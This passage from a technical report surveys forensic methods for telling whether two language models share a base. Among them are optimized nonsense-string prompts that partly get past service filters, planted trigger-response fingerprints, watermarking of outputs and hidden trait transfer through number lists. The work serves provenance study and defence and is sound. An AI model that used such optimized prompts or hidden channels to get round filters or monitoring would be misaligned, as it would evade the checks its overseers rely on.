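Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and one to five million for OLMo. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The clearest misses were three descendants of 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models, which had become much worse than their bases at predicting ordinary text. Six models that had learned from neither Pythia order all had p-values above 0.1. The trial did not include quantized models, whose weights are rounded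 to save memory.

Long further training did not remove the signal. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint from step 140,000, the test still detected the order of text from before step 70,000 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). The test also exposed another mislabelled Pythia model. EleutherAI's documentation says pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on text without duplicates, but the model's probabilities matched the order of the text with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), not the documented order (p = 0.91).

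Unlike unit matching, this test can distinguish a shared base from a shared random initialization. Two models that started with the same weights but trained on separately shuffled text should show no correlation with each other's training order. But the test would probably link two models that had different starting weights and the same text order, such as Models A and D in the Pythia family tree. A company that reuses one shuffled dataset for several pretraining runs could therefore cause false matches among its own models.

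### The cost with text-only access

An investigator can still run the training-order test if the interface returns no probabilities. The investigator gives the suspect model the first 16 tokens of a training example, has it generate one more, and records whether it matches the token that came next in the example. One attempt gives a very crude estimate of the probability, but the errors tend to cancel over millions of examples. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested OLMo-7B against its own training order with three million examples, one attempt per example gave a p-value of 0.00016. Four attempts per example lowered it to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

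A test of GPT-4.1 mini would have cost an estimated $179.20 at May 2025 prices. This is for eight million sequences of eight tokens, with one token generated at each of seven positions, or 56 million short requests. Repeating every request four times could cost up to four times as much. A company could afford that, but a limit on the number of requests could make the test very slow. A chat product may also reply to a fragment of a web page instead of continuing it, which would make the test's estimates unreliable.

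An investigator who can't query the suspect can sometimes work from text it has already produced. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the ancestor's training data. Even when the text came from the ancestor itself, this method needed 1.28 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025. A more sensitive method retrains copies of the ancestor on the last part of its training text in new orders, then checks whether the suspect's text is more probable under the real ancestor than under the copies. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B, the median p-value was 0.0014, although a quarter of trials gave values above 0.06. In experiments on tiny models, this second method stopped working once the suspect had trained on additional text equal to 1% of the ancestor's training run.

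The main obstacle is that few developers publish the training record. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order in which the model trained on only some of the text, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a result. Without such a disclosure, only the ancestor's developer can run the test.

### Prompts optimized on the ancestor

An investigator who has the ancestor's weights can use them to design prompts that identify its descendants. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LLMPrint. It uses 300 pairs of words from everyday categories, such as two animals or two colours. The prompt for each pair combines the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" with a string of 20 tokens, which a search algorithm adjusts until the ancestor is very slightly more likely to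 output one word than the other.

The algorithm changes the string one token at a time to reduce

−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + 0.5 |z₁ − z₂| + max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₁),

where z₁ and z₂ are the ancestor's raw scores for the two words, σ is the logistic function, and the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term rewards a preference for word 1, but the second penalizes any large gap, so together they are lowest when the words are almost tied. The last term keeps other words from becoming more likely than the chosen pair. An unrelated model has no particular reason to resolve hundreds of such near-ties in the same way as the ancestor.

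The investigator then counts how many of the 300 preferences the suspect shares. To set a threshold, Hu and colleagues ran the prompts on 13 unrelated models and took the mean score plus 1.64 standard deviations. If the scores of unrelated models followed a normal distribution, about 5% of them would exceed this threshold. In the main trial, which covered five base models and 693 descendants, the false-alarm rates were lower:

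| Result across the five bases | With token probabilities | With text only |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained descendants detected | 90–97% | 87–96% |
| Quantized descendants detected | 88–96% | 81–98% |
| Highest false-alarm rate | 0.6% | 1.5% |

An investigator needs only 300 queries if the interface reports probabilities. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is nearly as good as the full set of probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, using only this list did not change the detection rate for post-trained descendants and lowered the rate for quantized ones from 87.5% to 83.3%. When the interface returned only text, the researchers repeated each query 100 times, for 30,000 queries in total. Increasing the number of samples to 200 raised the false-alarm rate for Llama 3 8B to 9.3%, so an investigator should fix the number of samples before setting the threshold.

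Building the 300 prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. The prompts contain strings of apparent nonsense, which some services screen for. One filter let through 95% of the prompts and another let through 81%. In both cases, the prompts that got through detected over 90% of post-trained descendants.

### Stemma's characteristic mistakes

A model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions can also be a fingerprint. Capable models tend to agree on the right answer whatever their origin, but unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistake. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ask the ancestor 3,000 MMLU questions four times each, reordering the options so that each appears once under every letter. They keep a question if the ancestor picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders, that option is on average at least as probable as the best alternative,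 and an unrelated model picks it less than half the time. From these, they choose the 40 questions on which the ancestor most clearly prefers its wrong answer, with a penalty if the unrelated model often makes the same mistake.

The suspect model answers these 40 questions in all four orders, and the score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the ancestor's mistake. Before this test, Stemma needs up to 600 more queries to find a question format that the suspect answers reliably. Stemma also needs the ancestor's scores for the answer letters, but it needs only text from the suspect.

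The choice of questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its instruction-tuned version 32 times and as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 questions chosen by Stemma, the counts were 39 and 10. Guessing among four options would give 10 matches on average.

The main trial used 56 public models in seven families, with one quantized model in each family. Stemma detected 87.8% of the 98 related pairs at a threshold that falsely flagged no more than 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs. Related pairs could be two models fine-tuned from the same base, or a base and its descendant. The first kind resembles the case of an investigator who has two commercial products and no access to their possible common base.

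Zhang and colleagues also ran the suspect models under different settings. They added system prompts, including one that told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking, instructions to reason step by step, and passages retrieved from a separate collection. They also varied how randomly the model chose its words. Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. This detection rate is higher than in the main trial, probably because many pairs were the same weights under different settings, which made them easier to match. The result is still good evidence that an ordinary system prompt doesn't prevent Stemma from detecting a model's origin. A developer who expected the test could train a model to answer MMLU questions differently, but the researchers did not test this.

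### Agreement between outputs

If the investigator can only query both models, the simplest test is to see how often they continue the same text in the same way. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models T random prompts that have no obvious continuation and calculate the share of prompts on which their next tokens match:

μ = (matching next tokens) / T.

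Agreement of 70% is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated models also agree often. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. They report a relationship only if the suspect agrees with its suspected ancestor significantly more often than with every control. For example, if a suspect matches the ancestor on 70% of 1,000 prompts and the most similar control on 62%, the 8-point difference is nearly four times its standard error of about 2.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

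On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the real relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. The second figure, called precision, depends on how many of the tested pairs are related. For example, a test might detect 85% of related pairs and wrongly flag 7% of unrelated ones. If half of the pairs are related, about 92% of those it flags will be related. If only 10 pairs in 1,000 are related, it will flag eight or nine related pairs and about 70 unrelated ones.

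The controls can't rule out resemblance that comes from similar training data. In one check by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the test would have linked two independent Pythia models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

Formatting is a more immediate problem for anyone testing a commercial product, because a chat interface wraps each query in special tokens and often adds a default system message. Zhang and colleagues compared Stemma with output agreement on 5,000 prompts and with a reduced version of LLMPrint. They first used each model's recommended format, which was raw text for all the base models and a chat template for nearly all the others, then repeated the trial with raw text for every model. The table gives the share of related pairs each method detected with false alarms on at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

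| Format | Output agreement | LLMPrint, reduced | Stemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all ancestors | 19.4% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Recommended, instruction-tuned ancestors only | 32.7% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Raw text for every model | 81.6% | 8.2% | 89.8% |

Output agreement works well when models are given raw text, but commercial chat products usually don't accept raw text. The test in the second row comes closest to comparing two such products, because most of its models used chat templates. In that test, output agreement found only a third of related pairs. The test used the plain agreement rate without control models, so the full method might do somewhat better.

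The poor results for LLMPrint are harder to explain. To save computing time, the team used 100 prompts instead of 300 and 200 rounds of optimization instead of 1,000. But Hu and colleagues had detected 91% of Llama 3 8B's post-trained descendants with 200 rounds. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMPrint was correct about 95% of the time on a smaller benchmark, with access to token probabilities. An investigator should therefore test LLMPrint on models known to share a base, in the same format as the suspect, before relying on it.

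### Provenance sets

A model can have more than one ancestor on a list of candidates, for example if one candidate is itself a fine-tuned version of another. Qiu and colleagues test the whole list together and return a provenance set, meant to contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. They send 100,000 unfinished sentences to the target and to each candidate, always take the most likely next token, and give a candidate a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For candidate i they calculate

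tᵢ = (average distance of i − average distance of all candidates) / sᵢ,

where sᵢ measures how much the difference varies between prompts. The candidate most similar to the target has the lowest value. To find out whether this value is unusually low, they randomly exchange the candidates' distances within each prompt, recalculate the lowest value, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real value is lower than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the candidate joins the provenance set and leaves the list. The procedure then starts again with the remaining candidates and stops when none stands out.

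Suppose a target agrees with five candidates on 75%, 68%, 52.1%, 52.0% and 51.9% of prompts. The procedure would add the first two to the set, one after the other, and then probably stop because the other three are so close together. If all five had been that close, the set would have been empty.

The researchers tested this method on 455 models, most with no more than 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the sets it returned contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. In a separate trial, they used the method to decide whether a list contained any ancestor, and precision and the share of real cases detected were both above 97%. About 15,000 prompts were enough when there was one ancestor, while some harder cases needed around 70,000.

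The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the name "provable" suggests. It limits the chance of missing an ancestor, but not the chance of including an unrelated model. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates closest to the target, so if an unrelated model trained on similar text is closest, the guarantee applies to that model instead of the real ancestor.

The test's null hypothesis, that all remaining candidates are equally distant from the target, is also unrealistic. With 100,000 prompts, chance typically changes an agreement rate by only about 0.16 percentage points. But when Kuditipudi and colleagues compared Pythia-1.4B with ten unrelated models, the agreement rates ranged from 49% to 65%. Differences that large should make the procedure keep adding unrelated models to the set, and it isn't obvious why it stops as early as it does. The benchmark results therefore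 support the method better than the theorem does, but they cover only fine-tuned models under fixed settings, with no test of system prompts, random sampling or quantization.

### What an outsider can still test

When only one of the two models is open, the investigator can treat it as the possible ancestor and the closed model as the suspected descendant. Stemma is probably the best method in this case, because it needs few queries and still works when the model has a system prompt. The table shows which methods work with each kind of access.

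| Method | Queries to a closed suspect | Both models open | One model open | Both closed, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | Millions with text only | Yes, with the training record | Yes, with the training record | No |
| LLMPrint | 300 with probabilities, 30,000 with text only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stemma | 160, plus up to 600 to choose a format | Yes | Yes | Not in its published form |
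| Output agreement | Thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance sets | 15,000 to 100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token counts | Dozens to hundreds | Unnecessary | Yes | Yes, but only for tokenizers |

If both models are closed and neither developer will help, an outsider can still use output agreement, provenance sets and token counts. A few interfaces may also reveal enough about probabilities to recover the hidden size. None of these can establish a shared base by itself. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) concludes that token counts can show that two services split and wrap text in the same way, but cannot reliably show whether the models belong to one family.

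An outsider could also try a simpler version of Stemma. The published method uses the ancestor's internal scores, but anyone can find the mistakes a closed model makes consistently by asking it the same questions repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that chose 40 questions at random from those the ancestor answered wrongly. For instruction-tuned ancestors, it detected 55% of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, compared with 22% for entirely random questions and 86% for the full method. They still used internal scores to identify the wrong answers, so the results for two closed models might be worse.

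Two closed products are also more likely to be siblings than parent and child, since companies often keep the base itself private. Siblings differ by the changes made to both of them since the base. Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their grandparents less than their parents, though usually still more than they resemble unrelated models. Siblings are also two rounds of training apart, so comparing outputs might still reveal a shared base if both were lightly trained, but a negative result would be weak evidence against one.

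As with weight-similarity scores, the investigator should set the thresholds on models of known origin before testing the disputed pair. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* advises checking the fixed thresholds on models that were not used to choose them, and repeating the queries over time. It also warns against treating an uninformative measurement as evidence that the models differ. If a service refuses half of the test prompts, those refusals should count as missing data, not as disagreements.

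## Telling inherited weights from distillation and shared data

Two models can resemble each other because they inherited weights from the same checkpoint, because one was trained on the other's outputs, or because both were trained on largely the same text. Only inherited weights meet the shared-initialization condition, so an investigator still has to determine the cause of a resemblance.

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. DeepSeek made the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. It shares a base with the Qwen model and not with R1, but its long written reasoning looks like R1's, so someone who judged its ancestry by style would name the wrong base.

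### Weight tests on twins and distilled students

The weight tests described earlier would be much less useful if similar training data could make two models' weights match. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same text, Dolma 1.7, but with separately drawn starting weights and text order. They compared the models at four points in training, and the table gives the p-values.

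| Training so far, in tokens | Matching by weights | Matching by activations | Distance, with shuffles | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 |

Independent models should give values scattered between 0 and 1, and these are. Only the robust test's 0.027 at 18 billion tokens might cause concern. That test's values fell at every checkpoint, which four random numbers would do once in 24 times, and it is the only one of the four tests without a proof behind it. The twins had also trained on less than a hundredth of the roughly 2 trillion tokens used for Llama 2 7B, so the experiment doesn't rule out that shared data lowers the robust test's values late in a full pretraining run. The other three tests don't depend on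 the experiment, because their proof holds for any training data.

But an outsider who compared only the twins' outputs could easily mistake them for related models. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were, and at all four checkpoints the twins were closer to each other than Llama 2 7B was to any of the four descendants in the main comparison. This comparison is rough because it spans different model families, and barely trained models may agree partly because neither has learned much.

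For distillation, the best evidence comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) distilled 64 students, one for each combination of four teachers, four student models and four datasets. They tested whether existing fingerprints, including HuRef, REEF and the attention-weight score from the Pangu dispute, could link each student to its teacher. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a truly linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

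| Score | AUC for fine-tuned, pruned, merged or quantized models | AUC for distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef | 0.978 | 0.494 |
| Attention-weight spread | 0.931 | 0.500 |
| REEF | 0.891 | 0.514 |

Huang and colleagues present the results in the last column as a failure because they want to catch companies that copy a model through its outputs. The same results are useful for identifying a shared base, since distillation did not raise these scores.

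The same paper shows why an investigator should check what a method's designers count as a false alarm. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers, but both contain the language model Qwen3-8B. HuRef gives them a similarity of 0.969, which Huang and colleagues treat as a mistake. Their own method, AttnPrint, lowers the score to 0.653 by looking at how each model relates words to images. For an investigator who wants to know whether hidden traits could pass between the two models' language parts, HuRef's high score is the right one to use, and AttnPrint's lower score could mislead.

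### Lookalikes among separately trained models

Comparisons of behaviour can much more easily give the wrong answer. In an appendix, Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the output-agreement test to Pythia-1.4B, using passages from the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on, as prompts. They compared it with models including Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which EleutherAI trained in a separate run on the same collection with duplicates removed.

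| Compared with Pythia-1.4B | Relationship | Matching next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | Fine-tuned descendant | 82.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | Separate pretraining run | 79.8% |
| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | Fine-tuned descendant | 77.1% |
| Phi-2 | Unrelated, closest of ten controls | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Unrelated, farthest of ten controls | 48.8% |

The deduped model, which was trained separately, agreed with Pythia-1.4B more often than the Lamini descendant did and less often than the other true descendant, so no threshold can classify all three correctly. Adding the deduped model to the controls would prevent the false match, but the test would then miss the Lamini descendant.

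Kuditipudi and colleagues think it likely that all the models, including the controls, had trained on the passages used as prompts. It is uncertain how much of the extra resemblance between the two Pythia models comes from their shared data. The researchers call the two runs independent because each had its own text in its own order. That rules out a shared base, but not necessarily a shared random initialization.

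A second example comes from Jin and colleagues, who measure how often a model gives a target response to specially designed prompts. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 0.70 against v0.1, higher than any of v0.1's fine-tuned descendants, although Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the two versions as independent. Jin and colleagues avoid the contradiction by calling such models "related", a label that can include shared training data. An investigator who reads that a method found two models related should therefore check whether "related" refers to their weights.

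### Fingerprints that pass through distillation

Some developers plant a fingerprint in a model before release so they can recognise copies. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, describe one called PROSE, which changes how a model phrases the last sentence of its answers in one subject. For mathematics, they chose four sentence structures. One links a calculation to its result and then to a number, as in "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42." They fine-tuned a model on 500 answers that ended with these structures and 500 ordinary ones. To look for the fingerprint, they ask a model 100 new mathematics questions and count the answers whose last sentence has one of the four structures.

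Three models without the fingerprint produced no such answers in 100 attempts each. Since the true rate could still be as high as 2.95%, Sun and colleagues set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 2.95 + 18.58 ≈ 21.5,

which they rounded up to 22. An unmarked model should reach that number less than once in 1,000 tests.

They then distilled a fingerprinted version of Qwen2.5-3B, training the student on 1,000 of the teacher's answers and varying how many were about mathematics. When none were, the test did not detect the fingerprint. When 50 were (5%), the student showed the fingerprint in 57 of 100 answers, far above the threshold. With larger shares, the count levelled off at around 90, compared with 98 for the teacher.

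A high PROSE score could therefore come from either inherited weights or distillation. Sun and colleagues describe the student only as a new model, so it may have had the same base as its teacher, which could have made the transfer easier. But a program can detect the fingerprint in the text, so a student with a different base could probably learn it too.

None of the five rival fingerprints in the same experiments transferred to the student, whatever the mix of answers. Sun and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but it makes some of them more useful for telling the two explanations apart. One rival, CTCC, trains a model to give a secret response when the turns of a conversation are related in a particular way. The model still gave that response in all 95 tests after ordinary fine-tuning on any of four datasets, but the student gave it in none after distillation. The distiller had never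 sent the teacher a conversation of that kind, so the student had no examples of the response to learn from.

If a suspect model gives the secret response, inherited weights are a much better explanation than distillation. A missing response is weaker evidence against inheritance, because pruning away half the weights removed the response entirely from two of three models. Only a developer who planted such a fingerprint before release can use this test.

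Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test can rule out shared text as the whole explanation, but distillation is harder to exclude. Text generated by a model carries faint traces of the order in which that model saw its training data. A student trained on billions of tokens of that text might therefore pick up some of the pattern, though probably much less than a fine-tuned copy would keep.

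### Methods that look for distillation itself

Another approach is to test for distillation directly. A positive result could explain similar behaviour without a shared base, but it would not rule one out.

Huang and colleagues' second method, DistillTrace, relies on the idea that a teacher should find its student's writing unusually predictable. The investigator asks the suspect a question and has the candidate teacher calculate a probability p for each token of the answer. The answer's score is the average of

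log [p / (1 − p)].

Any model gives predictable answers to easy questions, so the investigator also scores answers from several reference models and subtracts their average. If the teacher typically gives the suspect's tokens a probability of 0.9 and the references' tokens 0.8, the difference in log-odds is about 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. The investigator then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the differences tend to be positive across all the questions.

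With 200 questions and four reference models, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.851 on the 64 students. It detected 33% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate fell to 12% when the models had system prompts and 10% when the researchers changed how randomly the models chose words. The queries to the suspect cost less than a dollar, but the method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. The results can also be hard to interpret, because a model that shares the teacher's base might write text to which the teacher assigns a high probability, even if it never learned from the teacher. The reference models would correct for this only if they shared that base too.

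Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use a more suitable reference, an earlier checkpoint from the student's own lineage. They measure how much more the later model favours each candidate teacher's outputs than the earlier checkpoint does, and pick the candidate with the largest increase as the teacher. They report that identifying a teacher is very difficult from the student alone but feasible with this comparison.

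The subtraction should also help separate the causes of resemblance. If the student and a candidate teacher descend from one base, so does the earlier checkpoint, so much of the inherited resemblance should cancel out, as should resemblance from shared pretraining text. The change between the two checkpoints remains, and either distillation or newer training text could explain it. It is hard for an outsider to find a suitable earlier checkpoint, because two versions of a closed product may have different bases, and developers often don't disclose whether they do.

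An investigator with the student's weights can search for test inputs more systematically. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for image models that needs only query access to the candidate teachers. The investigator trains a second network to generate pictures that the student classifies confidently, shows them to each candidate, and chooses the candidate whose answers are closest to the student's. With 100 pictures, this method identified the right teacher out of four for 87% of students trained on a standard set of small photographs, and out of three for 75% of students trained on ImageNet, a larger collection.

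The method always selects one of the candidates, even if the real teacher is not among them. It is also unreliable when distillation contributes less than half of the student's training objective, because the student may then be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model with the same architecture. Shi and colleagues got even better results on ten text-to-image models, but at least three of those students were pruned versions of their teacher, so the method may have been detecting inherited weights in those cases. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work.

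Someone who already suspects that a developer used a particular dataset can run a narrower test. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.918 for recognising the examples on which the researchers had distilled a Qwen2.5-32B model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method found 47% of them.

### Marking the teacher's outputs

The cleanest way to tell distillation from a shared base is for the teacher's owner to mark the teacher's outputs in advance. In the basic version, a secret key and the last two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, for the next token. The owner makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose green tokens, and a student trained on enough of this text develops a slight preference for them too.

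To test a suspect, the owner has it continue n passages and calculates g, the share of next tokens that are green. A model that has nothing to do with the key should choose them about half the time, so an upper limit on the p-value is

p = exp[−2n(g − 0.5)²].

If 55% of tokens are green over 1,000 passages, p is about 0.007. Over 2,000 passages, the same share gives about 0.00005.

Marking every text this way can make the teacher's answers noticeably worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce the damage by using a small stand-in for the student, which predicts which tokens a student would be likely to learn. They raise the raw score of each token t in proportion to

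q(t) × [1 − L] if t is green, and −q(t) × L if it is not,

where q(t) is the stand-in's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose L is 0.7 and two green tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001. Their adjustments are 0.18 and 0.0003, so the method strongly favours the plausible word and leaves the odd one almost alone. The basic version would raise both equally.

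In tests on school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 while the teacher answered equally well. The mark carried over to students built on both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, so the student did not need to come from the same family as the stand-in. Marking still lowers quality, and the signal weakens when only part of the student's training data is marked. The weaker signal matters because Xu and colleagues expect a company to mark only the replies it suspects someone is collecting for distillation.

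The owner adds the mark while the teacher is generating text, so it is not in the teacher's weights. Neither a sibling of the teacher nor an independent model trained on similar human writing would have it. A student could still pick it up indirectly, from marked replies posted online or from another student's outputs. With those exceptions, a small p-value is evidence of distillation, but not evidence for or against a shared base.

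### Names, phrases and mistakes

If a model introduces itself as another developer's model, that is weak evidence that the two share a base. Web pages contain many conversations with well-known chatbots, and a model trained on enough of them may give a famous name because it is the most likely continuation. Distillation can also teach a model its teacher's name directly if the developer does not filter it out. Conversely, a developer who builds on another company's model can easily change its name in post-training or in a system prompt. The model identifier that exposed Composer 2 was much better evidence because it came from Cursor's own software rather than from text the model predicted.

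Shared phrases are weak evidence that two models share a base. In the PROSE experiments, 50 examples were enough to pass on a habit of wording, and a commercial distillation effort could use many thousands. A developer may also unintentionally train a model on another model's characteristic phrases by using text from the web.

Shared mistakes can be more informative than shared correct answers, but some have other explanations. Many models repeat popular misconceptions, and two models trained on the same faulty answer key will get the same questions wrong. A distilled model can also learn its teacher's errors. Unusual errors in subjects that a distiller would have had little reason to ask about are better evidence of a shared base.

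Some experiments suggest that narrow distillation leaves much of a student's other behaviour intact. The PROSE fingerprint did not carry over to a student that had learned from 1,000 general answers and none about mathematics. Three fingerprints based only on a model's replies also had AUCs of about 0.50, or chance level, on Huang and colleagues' distilled students. If two models resemble each other only in, say, their step-by-step mathematics, distillation is a natural explanation. Resemblance across many unrelated subjects fits a shared base or shared pretraining text better, though very broad distillation would make these cases harder to tell apart.

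### How common distillation between developers may be

Several developers have accused others of distilling their models. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's public allegation that some third-party models came from distilling Claude through its commercial interface. Xu and colleagues cite a January 2025 Axios report in which OpenAI said DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' outputs. These companies have a commercial interest in the accusation. Xu and colleagues also write that developers lack statistically sound methods for proving it. Some developers deny the practice, as Microsoft AI did for MAI-Thinking-1.

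Nobody can turn such statements into a reliable rate. But Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of modern models as already heavily entangled, which makes it hard even to find clean examples for testing a detection method.

The more common distillation is, the weaker similar behaviour is as evidence of a shared base. Suppose a behavioural test flags 90% of pairs with a shared base, 50% of pairs linked only by distillation and 5% of all other pairs. If distillation links 2% of the pairs without a shared base, the test flags about 5.9% of those pairs, and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 15. If distillation links 40% of them, the test flags 23% and the ratio falls to about 4. A threshold set on older models, built when developers had few chatbots to distil from, could therefore make a match between two recent models look more significant than it is.

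### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations one at a time for a suspect model and a possible ancestor or teacher. If the two models share a base and one was also distilled from the other, they could show the signs of both.

| Observation | Inherited weights | Distillation only | Similar training text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small p-value from unit matching | Expected, unless someone has reordered the units or changed the weights heavily | Not expected, unless the student learned to imitate internal layers | Not expected |
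| Suspect's probabilities follow the ancestor's training order | Expected | Possible, but probably faint | Not expected if each developer shuffled the text separately |
| High agreement between outputs | Expected after light training | Likely in the subjects the teacher taught | Possible, sometimes as high as for a true descendant |
| Secret response to a planted trigger | Expected, though heavy pruning can remove it | Unlikely, unless the training data included the trigger | Not expected |
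| Planted habit of wording, as in PROSE | Expected | Expected if the data covered that subject | Not expected |
| Preference for the teacher's green tokens | Not expected | Expected if enough of the data was marked | Possible only if marked text had spread online |
| Later version closer to the teacher than an earlier version of the same lineage | Not expected from the shared base alone | Expected | Possible if the newer training text was similar |
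| Suspect gives the other model's name | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Same rare mistakes in many unrelated subjects | Likely after light training | Possible after very broad distillation | Less likely, unless the text contained the same errors |

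## Using hidden trait transfer as a test of a shared base

If hidden traits pass much more easily between models that share a base, then seeing a trait pass from one model to another is some evidence that the two share a base. The investigator does not need either model's weights, but must be able to fine-tune at least one of the models.

### The result that suggested the test

The idea comes from an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano could pass animal preferences to each other through lists of numbers. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reliably passed them to each other. This is consistent with the researchers' interpretation, based on an OpenAI interview about GPT-4.1, that only these two models share starting weights.

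The agreement is encouraging but a weak check on the method. If one of the six pairs had shown transfer for a reason unrelated to ancestry, there was a 1 in 6 chance that it would be the pair suggested by the interview. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also presumably the two largest of the four models, and may be alike in other ways. The lack of transfer in the other five pairs suggests that false positives are not very common, but five pairs are too few to establish a low rate. Even if 45% of unrelated pairs passed on traits, all five would show no transfer about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

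### Choosing traits and generating numbers

An investigator testing whether models A and B share a base should choose several traits, since many fail to pass even between copies of one model. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts successes for only 7 of 18 animals in the original results. The successes included bears, cats and penguins, and the failures included bulls, dogs and lions. It also helps to confirm, before generating any data, that each system prompt changes the teacher's stated favourite.

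Each teacher then continues thousands of number lists. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, collected 30,000 replies per teacher, discarded malformed ones and kept 10,000, so that every student had the same amount of data. Generating at least two sets of lists per trait, each with a different random seed, is worthwhile because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that differences between runs came mostly from the seed used to generate the numbers and much less from the training seed.

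Number lists suit this test better than ordinary text because *Subliminal Learning Across Models* showed that ordinary text can carry traits between unrelated families. For example, among five Pythia models with 410 million parameters and different starting weights, a bias toward entertainment topics passed through preference data mostly within and between two of the models. An investigator might easily have concluded, wrongly, that those two shared a base. Soft labels are unsuitable for the same reason, since Tang and colleagues found that they gave copies of one model no consistent advantage.

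### Students and controls

The investigator trains students in four combinations: A on A's numbers, B on B's numbers, and each model on the other's. The first two are positive controls, which show whether the method works on these models. The table shows how to read the results.

| A teaches A | B teaches B | A and B teach each other | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Strong in both directions | Evidence for a shared base |
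| Strong | Strong | Weak or absent | Evidence against a shared base |
| Strong | Absent | Absent | Unclear, since B may be a poor teacher and a poor student |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | No information |

Each model also needs control students, some taught by A and some by B, because any difference between the two models' ordinary number lists might affect a student's answers about animals. A third model, similar in size and age but known to be unrelated, can act as another teacher. If its traits pass to A and B just as well, transfer between A and B is little evidence of whether they share a base.

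### Scoring several traits together

The investigator can separate the trait from the general effects of training on numbers by asking every student about every animal. In this invented example, the figures are gains in percentage points over the model before training:

| Teacher's favourite | Student names owl | Student names cat | Student names wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat | 2 | 9 | 6 |
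| Wolf | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The wolf teacher's student gained 7 points for wolves, which looks like transfer until one sees that the other two students gained 5 and 6. A simple model of the gain for teacher i and animal j is

gain(i, j) = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + γ (only if i = j) + noise,

where μ is the overall average, rᵢ is the effect of teacher i's numbers on all animals, cⱼ is the tendency of any number training to favour animal j, and γ is the extra gain for the teacher's own favourite. When the table is complete, the usual least-squares estimate of γ is the average on the diagonal minus the average elsewhere. Here that is 28/3 − 17/6 = 6.5 points.

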